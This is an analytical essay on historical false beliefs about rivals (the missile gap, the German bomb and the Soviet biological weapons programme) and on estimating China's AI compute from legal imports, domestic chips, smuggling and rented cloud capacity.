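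The following spring, Khrushchev decided to put medium-range missiles in Cuba, where they could reach much of the United States. Roger Hilsman, then the State Department's intelligence chief, later connected the two events. He thought the Soviets already knew the Americans were superior, but were frightened that the Americans knew it too. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he mainly wanted to protect Cuba from an invasion, and that the missiles would also have evened the balance of power.

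The evidence that the disclosure led to the Cuban missiles is fairly weak. The Soviet Union was short of ICBMs with or without the speech, and the United States had backed a failed invasion of Cuba in April 1961, which gave Khrushchev a separate motive. The disclosure made a difference only if he would otherwise have kept bluffing. That is plausible, because he told his son that American belief in Soviet power mattered more than the number of missiles, but it is still a guess.

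The later Soviet buildup was much larger. In 1967 McNamara called it partly a reaction to the American one, because Soviet planners must have feared that the United States would become able to destroy their forces in a first strike. He had warned Kennedy in his 1961 memorandum that seeking such a capability would risk provoking an arms race.

Soviet planners had some grounds for this fear. The American Prospect (1994) published the record of a meeting on 20 July 1961 at which military and intelligence chiefs presented Kennedy with plans for a surprise attack. Some of the chiefs apparently thought the American lead in missiles would be large enough for such an attack to succeed in late 1963. In December 1960, a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, had warned two of Kennedy's advisers that the Soviet Union would respond if the new administration rearmed on a massive scale.

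It is unclear from the dates how much of the Soviet buildup was a reaction to the American one. The Soviets had chosen in about 1958 to wait for better ICBMs, so much of the growth to 91 launchers by mid-1963 must have come from plans made before Kennedy took office. The Soviet force grew fastest later, as the American buildup levelled off. That growth could have been a delayed reaction, since missile bases take years to build, or a drive for equality that would have happened anyway.

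The National Institute for Public Policy's *The “Action Reaction” Arms Race Narrative* (2021) criticises the idea that American restraint would have ended the race. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, observed that the Soviets kept building whether the United States built up or slowed down. The National Security Archive (2021) concludes from declassified documents that neither superpower wanted to be in an inferior position. If so, the American buildup probably raised the number of missiles the Soviets thought they needed, but Gilpatric's speech may have made no difference.

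McNamara did not expect the Soviets to try to catch up, according to *The Great Society and the Politics of Assured Destruction, 1963–1966*. When the United States had 800 Minuteman missiles, The New Republic reported that the Russians seemed to have dropped out of the arms race. American officials had overestimated the Soviet Union when it was building almost nothing, and then underestimated it shortly before its largest expansion.

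### Did the race make the weapons less safe?

In the race models, a false belief is dangerous because it can lead a side to cut its precautions. Buying too many missiles wastes money, but it raises the risk of disaster only if it makes an accident or war more likely.

McNamara's budget review of early 1961 shows that the American arsenal was already dangerous. An attack on about a dozen command sites could have cut the forces off from all high-level control, and this weakness also made them more prone to accidents. Because the bombers were so vulnerable, a president might have had to order an all-out response before knowing what had happened. No one had systematically tested how reliable the missiles were, though unreliable missiles mainly endanger the country that depends on them. One would expect a country in a hurry to deploy missiles before testing them properly, but the review does not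 attribute the lack of testing to the missile gap.

The risk of an accident then grew, because more weapons were ready for immediate use. About a third of bombers were on 15-minute alert in early 1961, and from August the plan was to have half. In 1963, according to Time's *Defense*, McNamara told senators that the number of warheads in the alert forces had doubled in two years. But the Berlin crisis is at least as likely to have caused the higher alert as the imagined gap, which officials were about to stop believing in.

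Other changes made the arsenal safer. Missiles that could survive an attack gave a president time to think, which was one of McNamara's main arguments for them. His department also fitted nuclear warheads in Europe with electronic locks that troops could not open without an input from the president, as he explained in WGBH's *Nuclear vs. Conventional Deterrent in Europe*. In the 2013 model, every precaution slows a team down, but in the 1960s some spending bought both strength and safety, although this justifies the first few hundred missiles better than the last few hundred.

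The case therefore offers good evidence that a false belief can waste money and little evidence that it leads a state to cut safety.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Missiles are much easier to count than AI capabilities. A launch site is large, stays in one place and looks much like other launch sites, so satellites could eventually show that the 1960 forecasts were wrong. Even an accurate count did not show which side was stronger. In a later study of the nuclear balance, published by the National Security Archive, American officials warned that the right indicators of military capability "depend on what you are trying to measure".

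An outsider can estimate a rival's stock of AI chips in a similar way, but photographs can't show how capable an unreleased model is. A false belief about a rival's AI could therefore last longer than the belief in a missile gap, which lasted four years, and it might be impossible to prove wrong even afterwards.

The missile race also had no finish line. By McNamara's figures, hundreds of extra missiles would have added almost nothing to the damage the United States could do, so a small lead was worth little. In the race models, whoever comes first wins a large prize. If advanced AI brings such a prize, a developer that wrongly believes it is behind has a stronger reason to cut safety testing than the United States had in 1961.

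The case is more useful for showing what happens after a government corrects its mistake. By the time the estimate fell, the missile programme had contracts, the backing of a powerful military service, a presidential promise and some sound military arguments, none of which depended on the Soviet Union having 150 launchers. A crash AI programme started in response to a rival's supposed lead could gain similar support within a few years. If so, better intelligence would help more before the government made large commitments than after.

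## Have false beliefs about a rival driven other dangerous programmes?

The American missile buildup outlasted the false belief that had helped to start it. Similarly, the United States began developing the atomic bomb partly because it feared a German one, and finished it after Germany had surrendered. The Soviet biological weapons programme is harder to judge because it is unclear how many of the people who ran it believed their own warnings about a secret American programme.

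### The fear of a German bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938, and physicists abroad soon worried that Germany would turn the discovery into a weapon. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that warned of the danger. The fear was reasonable at the time, because Germany had begun to support uranium research, controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia, and had some of the world's best nuclear physicists, including Werner Heisenberg.

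According to the Nuclear Museum, the Germans had concluded by late 1942 that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail. They continued their research but never turned it into an industrial programme, while the United States was starting to build one. The American lead therefore grew quickly, but Houghton's doctoral dissertation describes an American belief that the German project was significantly ahead. The Americans had good reason to be uncertain in 1939, but by 1943 they were mistaken, mostly because the facts had changed and they had no way to find out.

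General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered a mission code-named Alsos to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. Its soldiers and scientists moved through Europe with the Allied armies, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission (Europe)*. In Italy they questioned two physicists, Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick, who thought a German bomb would take at least a decade. Neither had done atomic research for the Germans, so this was only an informed guess.

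In November 1944, eight months before the first American atomic test, the mission found much better evidence at the University of Strasbourg, where Germany had installed several leading scientists. HistoryNet recounts that they refused to talk but had left papers behind, including correspondence with Heisenberg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. In a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, he later wrote that the papers also showed that German reactor research was far behind.

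### Why did the Manhattan Project continue?

By then the project no longer depended on the German threat. The United States was also at war with Japan, and in May 1943 the committee overseeing the project had favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, as the first target. The government had already built the factories and spent much of the money. Some officials also expected the bomb to strengthen their hand with the Soviet Union after the war. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its bomb programme, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

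Newsweek quoted Einstein in 1947 as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the magazine but say that he wrote this to Roosevelt, who had died in April 1945. The remark is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody could have known in 1939 that the German project would fail, so Einstein was regretting a decision that was sensible given what he knew. He also played almost no part in the American project after his early appeals to Roosevelt, and the government might have built a bomb without him. Fear of Germany probably affected when the Americans started more than whether they finished.

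It is harder to show that this fear made them less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that scientists on the Manhattan Project cited Germany's potential to catch up as a reason to put performance before safety. Their main example is the concern that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They report that the physicist Edward Teller urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests, but it pressed on. However, the first bomb test took place on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, so fear of a German bomb would not explain a refusal to wait at that point.

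American experts then made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. They thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, according to Houghton, but the Soviets tested one in 1949.

### A secret American programme that did not exist

The Soviet Union began developing biological weapons in 1928. The United States had its own programme from the Second World War until 25 November 1969, when President Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and converted its facilities. In April 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Britain's draft had included on-site inspections, but the Americans and Soviets removed them.

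At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. Leitenberg, who also wrote the main history of the programme with Raymond Zilinskas, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

Many people in the programme believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian agency that did much of the research, defected to the United States in 1992. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes his first briefing as a young army doctor in 1975. A KGB officer told him that the United States had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but that the Americans were lying. Alibek replied that he thought so too, and the conversation was over in five minutes.

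Slides on Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book from the University of Maryland's security studies centre, CISSM (2013), mention other such briefings, in which KGB officers told scientists that the United States was making biological weapons but never presented any evidence. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports on a talk in which Leitenberg said the Soviets assumed that the Americans were cheating because the Soviets would have done the same.

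The suspicion was false but not absurd. After 1969 an American army unit stayed at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the old centre of the weapons programme, to work on defences against biological attack. It hired some of the former weapons scientists. The method for growing bacteria is the same for a vaccine as for a weapon, so an outsider could not easily tell the two apart. The Americans invited Soviet officials to visit the converted sites in the early 1970s, but according to the slides the officials were dismissive.

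### The American deception

The United States had also encouraged the mistake. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviets false information about American chemical and biological weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was continuing a covert offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been too clever.

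Stopping the messages did not undo their effect. Wellerstein points out that the Soviets would hardly have believed a new message saying the earlier ones were made up.

The deception ended about six months before the Soviet decision to expand, so it could have influenced that decision. In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the deception may have led the Soviets to massively expand their work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that they also called it a "horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. But in 2014 Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both positions can be true if the false messages influenced how much anthrax the Soviets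 made but not whether they violated the treaty.

Leitenberg based his conclusion on interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists. None of the book's informants had heard of the deception. The Central Committee papers he obtained never mention it, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. According to the slides, the known accounts of that decision do not mention the deception either. Leitenberg's later view therefore seems more likely, although few people would have seen a secret intelligence report of this kind.

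### Was the belief a cause or an excuse?

The Soviets had other reasons to expand the programme. In a 1971 memorandum to the Central Committee, four senior scientists argued that molecular genetics could produce weapons that older methods could not. According to the slides, they wanted money for their field, which Soviet biology had neglected after a generation of political persecution.

The slides also suggest that Soviet officials saw the end of the American programme as a chance to gain a one-sided advantage. They could have had that motive only if they believed the American withdrawal was real, not fake. Different officials may have believed different things, or used whichever argument suited them.

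Accurate information about the Americans also helped the Soviet programme. The Soviets apparently copied the design of a small bomb from documents that the US Defense Department had published or declassified. Leitenberg finds that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the American programme before 1969. This is an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, and there is better evidence that accurate information helped the programme than that the false messages influenced it.

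In December 1991 a Soviet delegation inspected four American sites. Alibek, one of its 13 members, had expected to find weapons work. Before the trip, an intelligence officer had shown the team satellite photographs of a suspected test chamber at Fort Detrick, but the structure was a store of road salt. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, one officer stopped the bus and climbed a water tower to confirm what it was. Alibek noticed thick dust around the old waste tanks there and a notebook dated 1973. He learned that Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, while the Soviet Union had 2,000. The visit convinced him that the Americans had stopped their weapons work.

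His superiors drew a different conclusion. Before the team left, Yury Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, had told one member to return with evidence of American weapons, whatever he saw. Kalinin and that member then attached a summary to the team's report, claiming the visit had proved that the United States had a programme. The military directorate recommended that offensive research continue.

Soviet intelligence had never found any real evidence, so Alibek came to think that the most senior officials had always known the truth and had kept up the fiction to give their staff a sense of urgency. He was guessing, since he did not witness their decisions, and Leitenberg has warned that only some of Alibek's claims are right. The leaders may have been sincere despite the lack of evidence, because they could have thought the Americans were good at hiding things. But if Alibek describes the summary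 correctly, by 1992 the people running the programme were using the belief as an excuse. The belief was most plausibly sincere among ordinary staff, who had been told it for years and could not check it.

The programme shrank for reasons that had little to do with correcting the belief. In November 1986 the Soviet leadership was already discussing destroying its stocks, because it expected negotiations on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in October 1989, and the United States and Britain then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to close the programme. Boris Yeltsin banned offensive research in April 1992, but that September the United States and Britain said it was still going on. In 2014 three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

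### The accident at Sverdlovsk

In the spring of 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government later reported 66 deaths, while a scientist who had worked there told Alibek that 105 people had died. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the outbreak, which they misdate to 1982, to illustrate the dangers of developing biological weapons.

Alibek pieced together an account from people who had been there. According to it, a technician removed a clogged air filter and left a note, but the supervisor did not copy the note into the logbook, so the next shift started the machines without a filter. The plant was running three shifts around the clock, and pressure to produce may have contributed. But nothing in the account connects the missing filter with beliefs about the United States. Anthrax had also leaked from a Soviet facility at Kirov in 1953, when the American programme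 still existed.

The false belief could still have increased the danger without making anyone less careful. If it helped to enlarge the programme, it led to more plants, more anthrax and more chances for an accident. The race models leave out this effect, because in them the risk depends only on how many precautions each side takes.

Secrecy then made the accident worse. Nobody told the city's authorities at first, and when workers later hosed down roofs and sprayed the roads, they stirred the spores up again. In 1981 the government moved production to Kazakhstan instead of ending it.

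### How typical was the missile gap?

| Case | False belief | True position | Did the belief reduce safety? | What happened after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | The United States thought Germany was close or ahead. | By 1943 the United States was pulling far ahead. | Little evidence | The United States finished the bomb and used it on Japan. |
| Missile gap | The United States thought the Soviet Union was ahead or soon would be. | The United States was ahead. | Little evidence | The United States kept building missiles. |
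| Biological weapons | Soviet staff thought the United States had a secret programme. | The United States had stopped. | There was a deadly accident, but no clear link to the belief. | Biopreparat's leaders rejected the correction, and offensive work continued for a time. |

In all three cases the side that was ahead overestimated its rival. This may partly be because historians remember the huge programmes that exaggerated threats can produce, whereas underestimating a threat may lead to no programme. For example, the United States largely missed the Soviet biological weapons programme in the 1970s. Even Zilinskas, who later wrote a history of that programme, wrote in 1980 that no nation would be stupid enough to put a biological weapons plant near a large city.

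False beliefs about a rival contributed most to the atomic bomb programme, where they gave scientists and officials an urgent reason to begin. They probably sped up the missile programme, but the Soviet Union might well have expanded its biological weapons programme without them.

None of the programmes stopped when better information arrived, but in each case it arrived late. It would have been a fairer test if the Americans had learned at the end of 1942, when they were only starting to build their factories, that Germany had given up.

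## How much AI compute does China have, and how uncertain is the answer?

Chinese companies probably had access to about 3 million H100e of AI compute in 2026, including chips they rented abroad. The true figure could easily be 2 million or 5 million. American companies have several times more on any plausible estimate.

AI chips are hard to count because they are small, can pass through several shell companies on their way to a buyer, and can serve a Chinese company from a data center in Malaysia.

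### Adding up the parts

The most detailed public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the spring of 2026. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought legally, made at home, smuggled in or rented abroad. It gives its estimates as ranges, each of which it considers 90% likely to contain the true figure.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
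|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Rented foreign chips | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal imports are the part of China's compute that can be estimated best, because Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD are public companies that report their sales. About 1.5 million H20s provide almost half of the legally imported compute. Few chips have arrived legally since those H20s. Grunewald (2026) estimated in November, in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since Washington allowed their sale in December 2025. An H200 has the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100, so these chips add about 40,000 H100e. If China admitted the 600,000 H200s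 waiting in Hong Kong, its legally imported compute would more than double.

Huawei made over three quarters of the domestic compute, with Alibaba's chip business, T-Head, a distant second. ChinaTalk counted 650,000 of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C. Epoch AI has since put sales at 907,000 by the end of March 2026, which would raise the domestic total to about 1.1 million H100e. Growth depends mainly on high-bandwidth memory, which every Ascend processor needs and China struggles to make. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. But because of the memory shortage, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

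ChinaTalk's range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. That would be right if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel, and a rough calculation gives a narrower range of 2.2 to 4 million. The wider range may still be the better guide because it leaves some room for mistakes in the method itself, such as an overlooked supply route.

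### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk's smuggling figure builds on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. One new case can change such estimates substantially. ChinaTalk first estimated 240,000 H100e for 2025, then raised the figure to 312,000 after American prosecutors charged people at the server maker Supermicro in March 2026.

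Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) describes a fuller model. A smuggled chip has to be diverted from the legal supply chain and then sold in China, and Epoch AI makes two separate estimates of the total, one from diversions and one from resales.

The export-side estimate starts with a list of allegations from indictments and investigative journalism, covering about 157,000 chips, or nearly 300,000 H100e, by the end of 2025. Two cases account for almost nine tenths of this. In one, prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100e. The other is an apparent shortfall of 111,000 H100e at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, although Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips.

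Epoch AI then discounts the list, because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. For example, it allows for the possibility that only half of the Supermicro chips got there and none of Megaspeed's did. Finally, it divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Nobody knows this share. Epoch AI assumes a range of 10 to 80%, with a median of about 25%, and bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. (A note to the report gives the range as 10 to 60%.)

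The estimate from the export end has a median of about 530,000 H100e. At a detection rate of 25%, this implies that the known cases come to about 130,000 H100e after discounts. The table shows the total at other detection rates.

| Detection rate | Total if 130,000 H100e of known cases reached China | Total if all 300,000 did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 3 million |
| 25% | 520,000 | 1.2 million |
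| 60% | 220,000 | 500,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 | 380,000 |

Lowering the assumed detection rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the estimated total by eight, without any new evidence about chips. Epoch AI argues that detection should be easier here than in some other illegal trades, because catching a smuggler once often exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable for smugglers who are eventually caught, but it is little help in estimating how many never are.

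To estimate smuggling from the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, consistent with the 70 to 100 that reporters found, and generally assumes that each sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds roughly a fifth for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million because uncertainty about the number of sellers compounds uncertainty about how many chips each one sells.

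Epoch AI averages the simulated results from the two ends, with more weight on the export end, to reach a final estimate of 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than either range behind it, which makes sense only if the two estimates are largely independent. They overlap somewhat, because several brokers appear in both and the chips that reporters saw on sale in China in 2025 may include some from the Supermicro case. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000, but its range for the export end starts at 180,000. So a low total is probably a little more likely than the final range suggests.

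Epoch AI's figure is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were newer and faster. Their chip counts are closer, at 466,000 and 378,000. Epoch AI based much of its resale model on the CNAS study, so a mistake in that study could affect both estimates.

Trade statistics offer a more independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. If the $3.2 billion difference bought the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, about 180,000 H100e would have reached China through Malaysia alone.

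The newest estimate comes from *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which reported on 4 December that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. Judging by the servers in the Supermicro case, which would need a little over 100 megawatts, this could be as much as 2 million H100e. That is above the top of Epoch AI's range, though the newer estimate also covers most of 2026.

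The public part of their evidence is another mismatch in trade records. Such mismatches are normal, and the trade category includes ordinary servers, which China may freely buy. But the average unit that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary server. Some of the 2026 imports could be licensed H200 servers, but only about 40,000 of those chips are in the country, so they are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

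Grunewald also cites a press report, based on two anonymous sources, that a group of Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. If that is true, this one network handled more chips than all the cases on Epoch AI's April list combined, although the two counts may overlap. Most of the evidence since April therefore points to a total above 660,000.

### Rented chips

The least certain part of China's AI compute is what its companies rent from foreign data centres. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated in May that it was between 670,000 and 9 million H100e.

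She builds the upper bound by subtraction. Chipmakers sold about 20 million H100e from 2022 to the end of 2025. About 16 million remain after she removes sales to China and to companies that rent nothing out. Subtracting the compute that leading American developers use leaves 11 million, and removing some of the compute held by a mixed group of smaller buyers leaves 9 million. Chinese companies would reach this bound only if they rented every remaining chip.

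The lower bound counts the deals that journalists have reported. King thinks the truth is probably close to it, provided the reports are accurate, because known deals total far less than 9 million. She is surely right to dismiss the upper bound, but the lower bound omits unreported deals. Renting is generally legal, so companies have less to hide than smugglers do. Even so, when ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, none would say. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.03 million includes an allowance for undiscovered rentals, which seems more realistic, though the size of the allowance is a guess.

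A single contract can noticeably change the total. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Japan, or about 37,500 H100e. *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026) reported in October that Tencent was also renting 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia. Neither company has named the chip model. The deal provides 100,000 H100e if the chips are H100s, or 250,000 if they are B200s.

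Rented compute was also growing fast until recently. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a *South China Morning Post* story, gave a forecast of 1 million H100e for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The US rule of 19 November on remote access may already have made that forecast obsolete. Unlike chips in China, rented chips can disappear from the total when a foreign government changes its policy.

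Grunewald concluded in November 2026 that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Other estimates roughly agree. The share is 49% using Epoch AI's figure for smuggling, King's lower bound for renting and ChinaTalk's figures for the rest, and 52% using ChinaTalk's figures throughout. So for about half of China's AI compute, a rival's estimate rests on leaks, court cases and guesses about what they miss.

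### Does a second method confirm the total?

The day after publishing its count, ChinaTalk published a separate estimate by Nick Corvino, based on how much computing China's AI services need. He also arrived at 2.8 million H100e, and the two authors say they compared numbers only after finishing.

Corvino estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. He assumes that the chips serving them are busy 55% of the time, which implies 431,000 H100e. Training requires about 298 million H100e-hours a year by his estimate, or a pool of 128,000 H100e that works for about four months a year. Together these make about 558,000. He then assumes that only 20% of China's whole stock is at work at any moment, because many chips are in transit, newly installed or in reserve:

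558,000 ÷ 0.20 = about 2.8 million H100e

The 20% comes from conversations and commonly quoted figures. Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30% plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. That covers nearly all of ChinaTalk's range for the supply-side count, so almost any supply-side result in that range would have been compatible with this estimate.

The calculation also seems to count some idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for requests or for the next training run. If 20% is the share of all chips working at a given moment, as Corvino defines it, he should divide only the number of working chips by 20%. That number includes the 237,000 chips that serve users and an average of about 34,000 in training, which gives a total of about 1.4 million chips.

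The close agreement therefore deserves very little weight. The exercise is more useful as a check on the order of magnitude, since it would be hard to run China's AI services on 200,000 H100e or to find uses for 20 million.

### Official totals, buildings and satellites

A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, a government agency, that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. An H100 can manage about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and two in 8-bit, so the official total is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if officials measured it in 16-bit and 0.8 million if they used 8-bit. The higher figure is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but it would be risky to treat this as confirmation without knowing which arithmetic the officials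 used and whether they counted smuggled chips.

Verified public records give at best a lower limit on China's AI compute. In a note on AI investment, Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds and left China out of a chart of planned clusters, because too little information was available.

Data centres are easier to find than chips, but their capacity is a poor measure of AI compute. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, partly because ByteDance, the biggest tenant, is a private company and rents nearly all its space. Their own survey of more than 1,000 sites, from September 2026, finds over 24 gigawatts in China against 56 in the United States. This ratio of little more than two to one probably understates the American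 lead in AI compute, because many Chinese data centres have empty space and a megawatt of Huawei chips does less computing than a megawatt of Nvidia's. The survey also covers data centres of every kind, not only those used for AI.

Satellite images can narrow the estimate for a single site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. Because computers turn electricity into heat, Cottier and Bye worked out how much power the buildings could use from the size and number of their cooling units. They left out one of the three zones because it had few cooling towers, which suggested that it held no powerful AI chips. The four remaining buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. Water vapour over a cooling tower and blurred fan blades showed that some of the equipment was running.

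The images could not show which chips were inside. Cottier and Bye assumed that each building held the chips Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs were operating, equivalent to 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, even though satellites can photograph the site.

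### How large is the American lead?

Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger, one of the largest AI sites in China. Colossus 2 has roughly 1.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e), which is probably more than the combined compute of all the Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026, about 0.9 million H100e at rated speed.

The same is true of the two countries as a whole. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips. Even if China could use 4.8 million H100e, the top of ChinaTalk's range, more than 15 million of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 would remain, mostly in American hands. The two countries would be level only if China's total were close to King's upper bound.

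The world's stock has also grown a lot since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone came to 2 million H100e, equal to most of the total ChinaTalk counted for China.

Estimates of China's share still vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The share of just over 5% covers only chips that Chinese companies legally own. About 10% of the world's AI compute has physically ended up in China. ChinaTalk's total, which includes renting, is about 14% of the 20 million. An American official who thought China could use only 5% would overestimate the gap in compute.

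### Why a chip count does not show training capacity

H100e does not measure how fast a chip moves data between its memory and processor. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that AI work involves so much data that this speed can matter as much as the speed of arithmetic. Large jobs also depend on fast links between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore proposes a measure for inference (running finished models) that includes memory and communication.

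Estimates of China's compute depend heavily on how chips are measured. An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is fast, and according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than the H100 for inference. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's legal imports would be 1.7 million H100e instead of 460,000. The standard unit may therefore understate China's capacity to serve users.

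This total probably overstates how much compute China has for training. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 910C at 76% of an H100, based on Huawei's disclosures. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek put it at 60%. Using the lower figure would alone reduce the domestic total by about 145,000 H100e. Nvidia will not repair smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers can keep a large cluster of them running.

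A big training run also needs many good chips in one place. China's chips are of many incompatible types and spread over hundreds of sites. One smuggler told reporters that companies usually ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese data centres likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's 81,000 H100e. China could therefore have plenty of compute to run chatbots and still be short of places to train its next leading model.

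Rented chips may partly make up for this, because foreign data centres have newer Nvidia chips in large clusters. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because signals take too long to travel between the countries, but this delay hardly matters if a developer runs the whole job inside one foreign data centre. Rented compute may therefore be among the most useful compute China has for training, and it is also the part of China's total that outsiders know least about.

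## Do chip export controls reduce what the United States can see?

US export controls have probably made it harder for the public to tell how much AI compute China has. Their effect on what the US government knows is less clear, because officials also learn from the licence applications, inspections and criminal cases that the controls produce. Lifting the controls now might not make China's compute much easier to estimate, since China limits purchases of American chips for its own reasons.

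According to the argument that controls reduce visibility, Chinese companies that cannot openly buy the chips they want get compute in other ways that leave fewer public records. If the controls only prevented purchases, there would be no hidden chips to look for.

Controls can also leave China with less compute while making the amount harder to estimate. In a hypothetical example, an estimate of 5 million H100e that is accurate to within 5% could be off by 250,000, while an estimate of 3 million that is accurate only to within 40% could be off by 1.2 million.

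### Where the demand went

| Channel | What the public could see before the controls | What the public can see now | Who sees most now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal sales | Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from China | The same, but for far fewer chips | The sellers and the Commerce Department |
| Smuggled chips | Very little, but buyers had no need to smuggle | Court cases, news reports and odd trade figures | Smugglers and, in part, investigators |
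| Front companies | Buyers could use their own names | Company registers and investigative reports | The real owners |
| Rented chips | A few announced deals | Deals that journalists uncover | The company that rents out the chips |
| Chinese-made chips | Small numbers from young companies | Company statements, factory estimates and satellite images | The makers and the Chinese government |

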